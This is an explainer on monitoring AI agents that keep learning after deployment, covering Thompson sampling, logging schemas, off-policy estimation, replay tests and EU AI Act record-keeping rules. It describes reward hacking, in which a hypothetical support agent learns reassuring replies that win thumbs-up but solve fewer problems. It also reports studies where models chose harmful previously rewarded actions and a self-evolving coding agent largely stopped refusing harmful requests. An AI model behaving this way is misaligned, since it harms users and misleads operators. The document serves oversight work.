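# Monitoring AI agents that keep learning after deployment

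## How an agent that keeps learning can learn the wrong thing

A learning agent is an AI system that changes its behaviour while people are using it, in response to the outcomes of its earlier actions. With most AI systems, developers train and test a model, then freeze its parameters before release, so every user gets the same model. A learning agent continues to change after release, so it may pick up habits that nobody wanted and that no earlier test revealed. Its operators therefore have to monitor what it is learning as well as what it does.

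An agent learns from outcomes only if they change the agent itself. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a programming agent as self-evolving only if it keeps something from an experience and reuses it in later work, so repairing a failing piece of code is not enough by itself. Likewise, a chatbot that corrects its answer after a complaint has learned in this sense only if the complaint changes how it answers the next customer.

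A selection is one choice by the agent among its options. An observation is the outcome data that later arrive for that selection. An update is the step in which new observations change the agent.

### Three kinds of learning agent

Some agents store a probability distribution over how well each option works and update it by a known formula. In the Oralytics trial, one such agent decided twice a day whether to send dental patients a prompt about toothbrushing. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial.

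Other agents are models that their developers retrain on user feedback. Each update adjusts the model's weights to make behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding agent Composer this way and ships a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). It trained its autocomplete model, Tab, the same way. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of Tab's reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$ on average, so the model gets more reward by showing nothing whenever $p$ is below 25%. The developers did not write an estimate of $p$ into the system. They presume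 that the model forms one in its weights, and an operator has to infer that estimate from the model's behaviour.

The third kind revises its own program. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) presents an agent of the same name that edits its own tools, prompts and core code in a version-controlled repository, subject to review. Its longest-running public deployment, named Hope, has dealt with people over seven channels since February 2026 and decides for itself which of their complaints to act on. When people noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, Hope traced the fault and added a guard against duplicates to its code. Anyone can read such an update line by line, but that is not enough to tell what the new program will do. Lessons that an agent writes into a memory and rereads before it acts work much like program text.

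### Prior, posterior and Thompson sampling

The explicit kind is the easiest to follow. The agent starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity, such as the share of users who will like a certain reply. It then uses data to update the prior to a new distribution, the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next round.

The Beta distribution is the usual choice for yes/no outcomes. With parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, it gives a rate $\theta$ between 0 and 1 a density proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$. Its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Beta(1,1) is flat, meaning every rate is equally plausible. Each yes adds 1 to $\alpha$ and each no adds 1 to $\beta$. Three yeses in four trials turn the flat prior into Beta(4,2), a wide curve with mean 0.67, while three hundred in four hundred give Beta(301,101), a narrow one with mean 0.75.

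The agent still needs a rule for choosing. Always taking the option with the highest mean risks dropping a good option after a few unlucky trials. Thompson sampling avoids a hard cut-off:

1. Draw one value at random from each option's posterior.
2. Choose the option with the highest draw.
3. Observe the outcome and update the posterior of that option only.

An option with a wide posterior sometimes produces a high draw, so the agent keeps trying it as long as it might plausibly be the best. *From A/B to RL (2/3)* points out that one draw per option is enough because an option's selection probability, the chance that its draw is the highest, equals the posterior probability that it is the best.

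Agents built on language models can use the same methods. *Thompson Sampling for Agent Session Management*, a self-reported account, describes an agent named Bob that chooses which of its about 130 stored lessons to load in a session. It makes this choice by drawing a sample from each lesson's Beta posterior. Another language model grades the session afterwards, and a good grade counts as a success for every lesson loaded, whether or not that lesson helped.

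### A support agent that learns to reassure

A hypothetical customer-support agent can choose between reply A, which fixes the customer's problem, and reply B, which reassures the customer. The agent learns to increase its recorded reward, which is the number of thumbs-up clicks it gets. The operators' intended outcome is that the problem is still solved seven days later.

The operators fix the rate of B at 0.8 for the first batch of 200 selections, and the agent updates from a flat prior when the batch ends.

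| | Reply A (fixes) | Reply B (reassures) |
|---|---|---|
| True thumbs-up rate | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Still solved after seven days | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Selections in the batch | 40 | 160 |
| Thumbs-up in the batch | 22 | 104 |
| Posterior for the thumbs-up rate | Beta(23,19) | Beta(105,57) |
| Posterior mean | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Selection probability under Thompson sampling | about 12% | about 88% |

Let $b$ be the share of customers who get B. Expected thumbs-up per selection are then $0.55 + 0.10b$, and expected solved problems are $0.60 - 0.20b$. Raising $b$ from 80% to 88% increases expected thumbs-up from 0.63 to 0.638 and reduces expected solved problems from 0.44 to 0.424. With more data, the agent drifts towards giving everyone B, losing two solved problems for every thumbs-up it gains. When everyone gets B, expected thumbs-up are 0.65 and expected solved problems are 0.40.

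Nothing in this agent is broken. Its posteriors are accurate and Thompson sampling works as designed.

Experiments with language models suggest that this pattern is plausible. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested seven leading models of the time on 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Each case included a history of past actions and the feedback they had earned. In more than 60% of cases, top models chose the action that had scored well before, at the expense of the user or the business. One model, acting as a medical agent, reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Because the researchers constructed the histories, the figure measures how readily models follow a misleading record, not how often such records arise in live service. The team reported similar results when it simulated the interactions in full.

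### Four causes and the signs they leave

The support agent's problem is a wrong reward, or reward misspecification, which means that the recorded reward differs from the intended outcome in a way that makes the agent learn unwanted behaviour. Picking B is reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the recorded reward without serving the intended outcome. The agent doesn't need to scheme to do this; it only needs to count thumbs-up. The sign of reward hacking here is that thumbs-up rise while solved problems fall, so an operator who records only thumbs-up sees an improvement.

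The other causes can mislead an agent even when its reward is right. Microsoft engineers ran into all of them while running the Decision Service, a learning system whose uses included picking articles for the MSN home page. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) gives an unusually frank account of these problems.

A wrong log entry can be enough to corrupt the data. In a typical case, the system picks one article, an editor overrides it, and the log records the editor's article with the probability of the system's choice. In the support example, a business rule that silently swaps A for B would credit thumbs-up to the wrong posterior. Such errors can be detected when records that should match disagree, or when performance on fresh data differs from what the training data predict. Agarwal and colleagues measured the second gap by deliberately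 corrupting a day of real MSN data. With correct data, predicted and tested performance agreed to within 5%. Overriding a tenth of the choices made them differ by a factor of 3, and feeding the chosen option back in as an input made them differ by a factor of 8.7.

When the environment changes, old data that was correct becomes misleading. A policy trained on one day of MSN traffic earned 73% as many clicks as a freshly trained policy on the next day and 46% as many on the day after that. Continued learning, the intended remedy, works slowly when the posterior weighs all its data equally. Suppose B's thumbs-up rate drops to 0.45 after the first batch, well below A's. After another hundred observations of B, its posterior mean would still be 0.57, above A's 0.55. The sign of this problem is that the rate for the same reply changes over time in records that are otherwise consistent.

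The last cause is that the agent gets feedback only on the options it chooses. When it gives a customer B, it doesn't learn how A would have done. If A's first four customers had left only one thumbs-up, its posterior would be Beta(2,4), with mean 0.33, and an agent that always takes the higher mean would drop A and never gather the data to correct itself. Thompson sampling reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it tries a neglected option less and less often. The sign of the problem is an option whose observation count stalls while its posterior stays wide. Delayed feedback causes a related bias, because options whose rewards arrive quickly look better for a while. For example, quick clicks on clickbait articles could temporarily lead the Microsoft system to favour them.

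These signs overlap, and a falling rate of solved problems fits more than one of them. Calculating the rate separately for each reply helps tell them apart. If A still solves 0.60 of problems and B still solves 0.40, the overall rate fell because the agent changed its mix of replies. If the rates for each reply have changed, the more likely cause is the environment or the data. This check is less reliable for an agent that tailors its choice to the customer, because the kind of customer who gets each reply then changes too.

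### Why monitoring built for fixed models falls short

Monitoring a fixed model mostly means comparing current figures with those from a reference period. Because the model hasn't changed, any difference means that the inputs have changed or something has broken. That inference fails for a learning agent, because the agent itself may have changed and the reference figures describe a policy that no longer runs. In the support example, an alarm for falling thumbs-up ratings would never go off.

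Approval before release is also much less useful for an agent that keeps learning. Trella and colleagues note that established quality checks for medical machine learning assume that the model is final before deployment and that people can inspect it during training. An agent that updates itself during a trial has no final version to inspect beforehand, so they think full validation has to wait until the trial is over. By then, what the agent learned has already affected the participants.

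Another experiment by Shao and colleagues, again a test and not a deployment, shows how far behaviour can move between two checks. They let a coding agent gather strategies from ordinary programming tasks for three rounds, without changing its model's weights. The share of harmful coding requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although nobody had attacked it or given it harmful examples.

Operators also cannot rely on the agent to flag its own failures. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) changed the environment of self-revised programs and found that the programs' own checks missed at least half of the resulting failures in four of five test domains.

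### Should deployed agents learn at all?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue against freezing a system to avoid these problems if it still receives a reward signal in use and faces a world too complex to master beforehand. They reason that the agent's own actions change such a world, outside conditions shift, people revise their goals, and situations turn up that training never covered, so a frozen policy gets worse until someone notices and retrains it. They exempt cases like checkers, where an existing program already plays perfectly. As evidence they cite Lyft, whose continually learning system for matching drivers to riders brought in over 30 million dollars of extra revenue a year, and Cursor's Tab, which came to make 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Acceptance is close to what Tab is rewarded for, so the second result is weaker evidence of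 how well Tab serves programmers.

The argument for freezing an agent's policy is that developers can then test it at length, catalogue its failures and put bounds on its performance. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) also lists the burdens of continued training: training infrastructure, the risk that new training erases old skills, and a new round of safety evaluation for every update. Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy in a changing world is not safe either, which seems right. But they limit their claim to settings where the reward signal "exists and can be trusted", and most of the dispute is about whether that condition holds. The support agent's reward signal is plentiful and prompt, but it teaches the agent the wrong thing.

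One compromise, used by Tablan and colleagues, is to freeze the model's weights and let the agent write lessons into an external memory. With only the success or failure of each attempt as feedback, this raised the agent's success rate on simulated banking requests to 1.6 times the baseline. But the benchmark's feedback was always correct, unlike thumbs-up clicks, and the coding agent that stopped refusing harmful requests also had frozen weights. Another compromise is to require a person's approval. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites a deployed agent's source code in response to recorded failures, replays those failures against the new version, and installs it only after the user agrees. At Composer's fastest pace, the user would have to make four or five such decisions a day.

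## What to record about each choice, each outcome and each update

Operators can distinguish the causes of unwanted learning only if they know what the agent chose, how likely it was to choose it, what happened next, and which data then changed the agent. Ordinary software logs leave much of this out. A web server, for example, logs the page it sent, but not the pages it might have sent instead or how likely each one was. Operators of a learning agent need a record of every selection, observation and update, with identifiers that link them. Nobody should edit these records. When better data arrive, the system adds a new record.

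### A schema for the three records

The samples below follow one customer through the support agent's first batch, in which the operators had fixed the rate of reply B at 0.8. This customer happened to get reply A.

| Selection field | Sample |
|---|---|
| Selection ID | s-0117 |
| Time | 2 March, 10:14:07 |
| Context as the agent saw it | billing problem; basic plan; two earlier contacts |
| Options available | A, B |
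| Selection probability | A 0.20, B 0.80 |
| Option chosen | A |
| Option delivered | A |
| Random seed | support-agent/s-0117 |
| Version | policy 1, code 4.2 |

The recorded context has to be a copy of the values the agent used, because another process may later change the database they came from. Agarwal and colleagues, who built Microsoft's Decision Service, had this problem with the browsing histories of MSN readers. To measure the harm, they reset the history to a default value in 20% of the training records from a day of MSN data. The policy's predicted performance then differed from its tested performance by a factor of 1.2. Removing the readers' demographic data made the two differ by a factor of 2.4.

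The context to record also includes any values the system guessed. HeartSteps is a phone-based programme that decides five times a day whether to suggest physical activity. In one deployment, recent step counts sometimes arrived too late, so the algorithm used imputed counts instead. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, report that nobody logged the imputed counts and that the real ones later overwrote them. As a result, analysts could no longer reconstruct the data the algorithm had used for some decisions.

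Each record should list the options available at the time. Otherwise, a run of Bs could look like a learned preference for B when the agent could not offer A because no technician was working. The option chosen and the option delivered need separate fields because a business rule or a member of staff may change the agent's choice before it is delivered, and the record should then identify who or what changed it. The version field has to cover code as well as learned parameters. During the pilot of MiWaves, a programme to help young adults cut down on cannabis, the developers found a bug that made the algorithm get the time of day wrong. They fixed it mid-study and gave the new code its own version number, so analysts can attribute each decision to the code that made it.

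An outcome can produce several observations, which arrive at different times:

| Observation field | Thumbs-up | Seven-day follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Observation ID | o-0117-1 | o-0117-2 |
| Link to selection | s-0117 | s-0117 |
| Raw outcome data | no click within 24 hours | customer answered "still working" |
| Reward components | thumbs-up = 0 | solved = 1 (not part of the recorded reward) |
| Time of the outcome | none | 9 March, 16:28 |
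| Arrival time | 3 March, 10:14 (window closed) | 9 March, 16:30 |
| Missing or late | missing, default 0 used | on time |

For this customer, the agent counted a failure against A, although A had fixed the problem. The link to the selection makes such cases easy to find. Without the raw data, operators can't tell whether a reward of zero means that the customer pressed thumbs-down, ignored the buttons, or clicked but the click got lost. With raw data, they can also define a better reward later and apply it to old selections. Oralytics, the toothbrushing trial, keeps its raw sensor data partly because its main analysis concerns brushing quality, which is only one part of the reward. Ghosh and colleagues recommend also storing the time on the user's device, since a slow connection delays the data's arrival at the server.

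| Update field | Sample |
|---|---|
| Update ID and time | u-0001, 5 March, 02:00 |
| Data included | thumbs-up observations for 200 selections, in stored order |
| Data excluded, with the reason | two conversations in which staff were testing the system |
| Posterior before | A: Beta(1,1); B: Beta(1,1) |
| Posterior after | A: Beta(23,19); B: Beta(105,57) |
| Code version | 4.2 |
| Reward-function version | r1 (thumbs-up = 1, anything else = 0) |
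| Resulting policy | policy 2 |

### Updates without a posterior

A retrained model has no posterior to record, so its update record identifies the weights before and after, for instance by a checksum of the stored files, along with the training batch, training settings and reward function. That is enough to restore either model, but people can't tell what a model has learned by reading billions of weights. It therefore helps to run both models on the same fixed set of contexts and record how each one behaves. For an autocomplete model like Cursor's Tab, the record could include the share of a thousand fixed code snippets on which each version shows a suggestion. If that share falls, operators can tell that this update made the model more cautious.

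The selection probability also takes more thought when a model writes free text. A language model produces a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole reply is the product of the tokens' probabilities. If each of 100 tokens had a probability of 0.9, the whole reply had a probability of about 0.00003, which is of little use for the estimates below. It works better to define broad options, such as "fix" or "reassure", or "show" or "don't show", and to record the probability of the chosen option.

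For an agent that revises its own program, including its prompts and stored lessons, the update record holds the versions before and after the edit, the difference between them, the failures or complaints that prompted the edit, the test results and the name of whoever approved it. These agents often choose by a fixed rule, which leaves no useful selection probability to record. The operators can create one by keeping the old version in service for a known, randomly chosen share of customers, say 10%. The versions are then the options, and each selection record stores which version served the customer and the probability of that assignment.

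### How the Decision Service joins rewards to choices

The Decision Service dates from 2016 but is still a good model for this kind of record-keeping. Agarwal and colleagues built it after failures in their own deployments and in other people's, which they sort into four classes. The first three are partial feedback and bias, incorrect data collection, and changes in the environment. As described earlier, these can mislead an agent even when its reward is right. The fourth, weak monitoring and debugging, is a problem for the operators. Most systems could not reproduce a live run offline or estimate what another policy would have done, so teams had to run a new A/B test on live users each time they wanted to find out.

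The service answers these failures with a loop of four components:

1. Explore receives a context $x$ and a unique key $k$ from the application and chooses an option $a$ at random, with probabilities that the current policy sets. It returns $a$ and immediately sends $k$, $x$, $a$ and the selection probability $p$ to the log.
2. Log waits for a reward $r$ with the same key and joins it to the choice.
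3. Learn trains a new policy on the joined records $(x, a, r, p)$ and gives it a unique ID.
4. Deploy stores the policies, and the explore component fetches the latest one.

On the MSN home page, the service deployed a new policy every five minutes and chose at random in a third of cases.

The reward has to be joined to the choice later because it doesn't exist when the agent chooses, and it usually arrives by another route. For example, MSN's servers picked the articles, but readers' browsers reported the clicks. If $x$, $a$ and $p$ are recorded when the agent chooses, nobody has to reconstruct them when the click comes in. The key then links the reward to the choice, which is safer than matching by customer and time, since one customer may have two conversations on the same afternoon.

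How long to wait for the reward matters as much as the matching. Suppose that customers who get B click within the hour because they feel better, while customers who get A click the next day, after trying the fix. If an update ran six hours after the batch and counted every missing click as a zero, it would record no successes for A in 40 trials. A's posterior would be Beta(1,41), with a mean of 0.02, although its true rate is 0.55. Ignoring selections without a click is no better, because it removes customers who were never going to click and makes both replies appear to succeed every time.

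The Decision Service avoids this by holding every selection for the same length of time, regardless of which option was chosen or how quickly its reward arrived. It then releases the selection joined with its reward, or with a default reward if none has arrived. On MSN, the wait was ten minutes. When Agarwal and colleagues simulated the fault by moving the clicks on the two most popular articles ahead of the rest, predicted performance was 1.3 times as high as tested performance. The ratio rose to 1.7 with a learner that never reduces the weight of new data.

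The drawback of a uniform delay is that the agent learns later. The support agent could learn from thumbs-up after a day but would need at least a week to learn from solved problems. Rewards that arrive after the window closes should go into the log with a late flag, without changing the value the agent already used. If many rewards arrive late, the window is too short.

The log should record some missing outcomes as unknown rather than zero. Zero is right for a missing thumbs-up, because a customer who doesn't click hasn't given one, but a customer who doesn't answer the seven-day follow-up may well have a solved problem. Suppose reply A solves 60% of customers' problems and reply B solves 40%, and half of A's customers and nine tenths of B's answer the follow-up. Scoring silence as unsolved would put A at $0.60 \times 0.5 = 0.30$ and B at $0.40 \times 0.9 = 0.36$, so the worse reply would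 look better.

### Estimating what another policy would have done

With the selection probabilities stored, operators can estimate how a different policy would have performed without running it. In the first batch, the agent chose A for one customer in five, so each customer who got A can stand in for five customers. Inverse propensity scoring, the method in the Decision Service, applies this idea to every record ("propensity" is another word for the selection probability). For a policy $\pi$ that would choose option $\pi(x)$ in context $x$, the estimated average reward is

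$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t)=a_t\}\,r_t}{p_t}$$

Here $N$ is the number of selections, $a_t$ is the option chosen in selection $t$, $r_t$ is its outcome and $p_t$ is the stored probability of choosing it. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if $\pi$ would have made the same choice and 0 otherwise.

To see why this works, take one context $x$ and let $\bar r(x,a)$ be the average outcome of option $a$ in that context. The agent chooses $a$ with probability $p(a \mid x)$, so the expected contribution of a selection is

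$$\sum_a p(a \mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x)=a\}\,\bar r(x,a)}{p(a \mid x)} = \bar r(x,\pi(x))$$

The two probabilities cancel, leaving the average outcome of the option that $\pi$ would choose. The estimate is therefore right on average, whichever policy collected the data, as long as that policy had a nonzero chance of choosing $\pi$'s option.

In the support agent's batch, 24 of the 40 customers who got A still had a solved problem after seven days, as did 64 of the 160 who got B. The estimates for always choosing A and always choosing B are

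$$\hat V(\text{always A}) = \frac{24/0.2}{200} = 0.60 \qquad \hat V(\text{always B}) = \frac{64/0.8}{200} = 0.40$$

For thumbs-up, the same calculation gives 0.55 and 0.65, so the log already contains the conflict between the recorded reward and the intended outcome. Operators who hold back the first update until the seven-day outcomes arrive can also score the policy that the update would produce. It chooses A 12% of the time and B 88% of the time, so these probabilities take the place of the indicator:

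$$\frac{0.12 \times 24/0.2 + 0.88 \times 64/0.8}{200} = 0.424$$

That is worse than the 0.44 the agent achieved in the batch, and finding this out did not require using the worse policy on any more customers.

The weighting made no difference to the estimates for A and B, because every customer had the same chance of getting A and the plain success rates were already correct. It does make a difference when the agent tailors its choice. Suppose that half of the 200 customers have easy problems and half have hard ones, and that the agent chooses A more often for the hard ones:

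| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 100 |
| Selection probability of A | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Solved with A | 8 of 10 | 12 of 30 |
| Solved with B | 54 of 90 | 14 of 70 |

The plain success rates are 20 out of 40 for A, or 0.50, and 68 out of 160 for B, or 0.43. These rates understate A's advantage because 30 of A's 40 customers had hard problems, against 70 of B's 160. Inverse propensity scoring gives $(8/0.1 + 12/0.3)/200 = 0.60$ for A and $(54/0.9 + 14/0.7)/200 = 0.40$ for B, the rates each reply would achieve if every customer got it.

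Operators can use the same log to evaluate any number of policies. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that evaluating a billion policies this way takes no more data than running 21 A/B tests. But the estimates are noisy when the probabilities are small. With 200 selections, the standard error is about 0.12 for always choosing A and 0.04 for always choosing B, and the gap of 0.20 between them is only about one and a half standard errors. Operators would want several more batches before relying on it. If the probability of A fell to 1%, each customer who got A would count as a hundred, and a few lucky cases could dominate the result. The estimates also predict future results only while the environment stays the same.

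### Wrong, missing and zero probabilities

All of this requires $p$ to be the probability in force when the agent made the choice. If nobody stored it, an analyst may be able to work it out from the policy version and the context, but guessing can badly distort the estimate. For example, if the analyst applies the second batch's probabilities, 0.12 and 0.88, to the first, the estimate for A becomes $(24/0.12)/200 = 1.00$, which would mean A solved every problem.

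Overrides like those of MSN's editors cause similar errors. Suppose that a cost-saving rule in the support system randomly replaces half of the agent's As with B. The agent chose A for 40 customers. Of these, 20 still get A, which solves 12 of their problems, and 20 get B, which solves 8. If the log stores the delivered reply with the agent's original probability of choosing A, those 8 successes count towards B with a weight of $1/0.2$. B's estimate rises to $(64/0.8 + 8/0.2)/200 = 0.60$, and A's falls to $(12/0.2)/200 = 0.30$.

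| What the log contains | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| The correct probabilities | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The next policy's probabilities | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Half of the As replaced, only the delivered reply stored | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Half of the As replaced, both replies and the rule stored | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The last row is correct because an analyst who knows about the rule can calculate the true chance of delivery, which was 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. This correction is possible only because the rule acts at random. If the rule had blocked A for every customer on the basic plan, the analyst could not learn from the log how A would have worked for them.

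No analysis can estimate how well an option would have done if the agent had zero probability of choosing it. For example, an agent that always takes the option with the higher mean would choose B with probability 1 and A with probability 0. The sum for always choosing A then has no terms, so the formula returns 0, which looks like a terrible result for A when the result is actually unknown. Software that computes these estimates should not return one in this case.

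Operators can prevent the problem by setting a minimum probability for every option. For the support agent, a 10% minimum for A would lower expected thumbs-up per customer from 0.65 to 0.64 at most, a small loss in exchange for knowing whether A still solves more problems. If an option could hurt someone, trying it may be too risky. It is then better to leave it off the list of available options and accept that the log will contain no evidence about it.

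### The replay test

A set of records may look complete and still have gaps. The replay test checks whether the stored events are enough to reproduce everything the agent learned and chose:

1. Start from the first stored prior and apply each update's included observations in their stored order, using the stored code and reward function. The result should match the stored posterior after the update, which should also be the posterior before the next one.
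2. For each selection, load the version in force at the time and recompute the selection probabilities from the stored context and options. Then draw again with the stored seed. The option should be the same as the one in the record.
3. Check that every observation links to a selection, and that every selection has either an outcome or a missing flag.

If a replay of the first batch gave A a posterior of Beta(22,19) instead of Beta(23,19), one thumbs-up reached the live agent but not the log. The search for a cause should start at the first mismatch. Agarwal and colleagues diagnosed several failures just by finding where the offline run differed from the live one, and in some cases they found that data had gone missing. Replay also helped them trace an MSN model's poor performance to a bug in the learning software, after they had ruled out their other components.

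Operators can replay random choices if the system is designed for it. The Decision Service starts a new random number generator for each selection and seeds it with the selection's key and the name of the application. An operator can therefore replay one choice without replaying all the earlier ones, and two applications that use the same key don't make the same draws. The service also stores the order in which the learner processed events, along with scheduled changes such as MSN's daily reset of the learning rate. Its designers had not yet tested full replay with several learners running in parallel.

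Two live health trials, Oralytics and MiWaves, have passed part of this test. Ghosh and colleagues report that researchers in both trials rebuilt the model parameters for every update and matched them against the deployment logs. Ghosh and colleagues advise running the same check before launch, while a missing field can still be added.

Large models are harder to replay exactly, because parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. Repeating an update also takes about as much compute as the original training did. A practical compromise is to replay selections from the stored weights, allow a small tolerance, and repeat only a sample of the updates. If an agent calls outside services, the log should also include their responses, since the same call may return something else a month later.

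Passing the test means that the records are complete and consistent, but not necessarily accurate. A log that stores the wrong reply every time will replay perfectly, and so will a log of the support agent's steady drift towards reassurance.

### Storage, sampling and personal data

These records are tiny for the support agent but can be enormous for a large service. MSN handled thousands of requests a second, each with tens of candidate articles and about 1,000 features per article. At a thousand requests a second and 30 articles per request, storing every feature as a four-byte number would take about 10 terabytes a day. Most of that is repetition, because the same article appears in many selections. The Decision Service therefore sends an article's features only occasionally and otherwise sends a reference to them. At one kilobyte per selection, the same traffic would need about 86 gigabytes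 a day, plus one copy of each article's features whenever they change. The reference must point to a fixed copy rather than a live database, because features in a live database may change after the choice is made.

Wearable devices run out of space sooner, since some sensors take up to 100,000 readings a second. Ghosh and colleagues recommend lossless compression and warn teams to keep the decompression code. A device should overwrite its copy of the data only after the upload has succeeded. If the raw data are too large to keep, the log should include at least the features the algorithm used and the code that computed them.

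Operators can also save space by keeping only a sample of the records. They can still estimate averages safely if the system stores the probability with which it kept each record. Suppose they keep all 112 unsolved cases from the first batch but only a tenth of the 88 solved ones, or about 9. Only 7% of the cases in the sample are solved, but counting each solved case ten times gives about 45%, close to the true 44%. A sample is not enough to reproduce an update, however, because the replay needs every observation that went into it. It makes more sense to keep the small fields for every selection and sample only the bulky ones, such as full transcripts.

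Customer messages are also personal data, which is a good reason not to keep them long. Operators can store the text separately, under a random ID and with an early deletion date, and keep in the main log only the features that the agent used. Those features still need care, since a rare combination can identify someone. One company that wanted to use the Decision Service for technical support addressed its privacy concerns by running the whole service in its own cloud account.

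Erasing a customer's data at their request may make it impossible to replay the update that used it, but replay can resume from the next stored posterior. If a model has been retrained on a message, deleting the message from the log does not remove its influence from the weights.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some record-keeping, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and Annex I covers regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. An agent that learns to rank job applicants would be covered, but an ordinary customer-support agent usually would not.

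The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also support monitoring by the provider after the system goes on the market and by the organisation that uses it. The article names specific fields only for remote biometric identification systems. For other systems, the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* advises providers to work out what to log from the risk assessment and the system's intended purpose.

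Article 12 therefore doesn't mention selection probabilities or posteriors, and how much it requires is debatable. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough where people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight. The schema above is open to the same criticism, because it records who overrode a choice but not what that person saw or why they stepped in. A provider whose staff review the agent's choices should add both.

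The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. It calls this a feedback loop and requires suitable measures against any that remain, but doesn't prescribe a method. Stored selection probabilities are one way to measure such a loop and correct for it, as when separating A's success rate from the effect of the hard cases it received. It is less clear whether the rule covers a badly chosen reward, since thumbs-up data can be free of bias and still teach the agent the wrong thing.

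Checking for bias may require sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. In July 2026 the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI added Article 4a to the AI Act. It allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The permission also covers other AI systems where bias could seriously affect people, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Article 4a does not require anyone to run these checks.

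Articles 12 and 15 do not apply yet. The Omnibus moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by October 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new dates will hold even if the remaining standards are not ready. It adds that, in general, a high-risk system already on the market by its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For an agent that rewrites its own program, the update records would be the main evidence of whether its design has changed significantly.

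## Charts and traces that show how the agent's beliefs change

A complete log lets operators reconstruct everything an agent has learned, but nobody will read it record by record. Charts drawn from the log let operators spot an odd change in the agent's beliefs soon after the update that caused it. They can then use traces to find the conversations behind the change.

### The charts worth having

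For an agent with Beta posteriors, every chart below can be plotted directly from the selection, observation and update records. In the formulas, Beta($\alpha,\beta$) is an option's posterior before an update, and $N=\alpha+\beta$. The update adds $n$ observations, $k$ of them successes, and moves the posterior mean from $m$ to $m'$.

| Chart | Formula | Normal pattern | Faults it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
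| Posterior mean and spread of each option | $m=\alpha/N$ and $s=\sqrt{m(1-m)/(N+1)}$ | The band $m \pm 2s$ narrows, and the mean mostly stays inside earlier bands | A sudden step (bad data) or a steady march out of the old band (changed environment) |
| Selection probability of each option | Chance that the option's draw is the highest | Gradual movement; the agent's actual choices match the probabilities | A collapse to 0 or 1; choices that don't match (overrides) |
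| Size of each update | $d=(m'-m)/s$, or the Kullback-Leibler divergence | $d$ mostly within $\pm 2\sqrt{n/(N+n)}$ | One batch that moves a belief much further than it should |
| Observations behind each belief | $N$ minus the prior's $\alpha+\beta$ | Grows by one for each selection whose outcome is due | A stall (neglected option) or a jump (duplicates) |
| Predicted against observed reward | $nm$ against $k$ | The gap scatters around zero | A gap that keeps the same sign |
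| Reward by component | Average of each $w_j r_j$ in $R=\sum_j w_j r_j$ | Components keep roughly the same proportions | One component rises while another falls |
| All of these by user group | The same formulas within each group | Similar curves, but noisier | A fault confined to one group |

A narrow band means the agent has a lot of data, but the data may still be wrong. Suppose a bug stored each of reply A's 40 first-batch outcomes twice. A's posterior would be Beta(45,37) instead of Beta(23,19). The mean would still be 0.55, and the standard deviation would fall from 0.076 to 0.055, which looks like healthy learning. The observation count would reveal the bug, because it would be 80 after only 40 selections.

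With two options, the selection probability of A under Thompson sampling is roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_A-m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After the first batch this gives $\Phi(-0.10/0.085)$, or 12%. The fraction inside the brackets is the standardised advantage of A, and it deserves its own line on the chart, because many agents limit their selection probabilities. HeartSteps, the physical activity programme, kept the probability of sending a suggestion between 0.2 and 0.8. A chart of that probability goes flat at the limits even while the underlying belief keeps moving.

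The normal range for the size of an update follows from the Beta formulas. The new mean is $(\alpha+k)/(N+n)$, so the shift is

$$m'-m=\frac{k-nm}{N+n}$$

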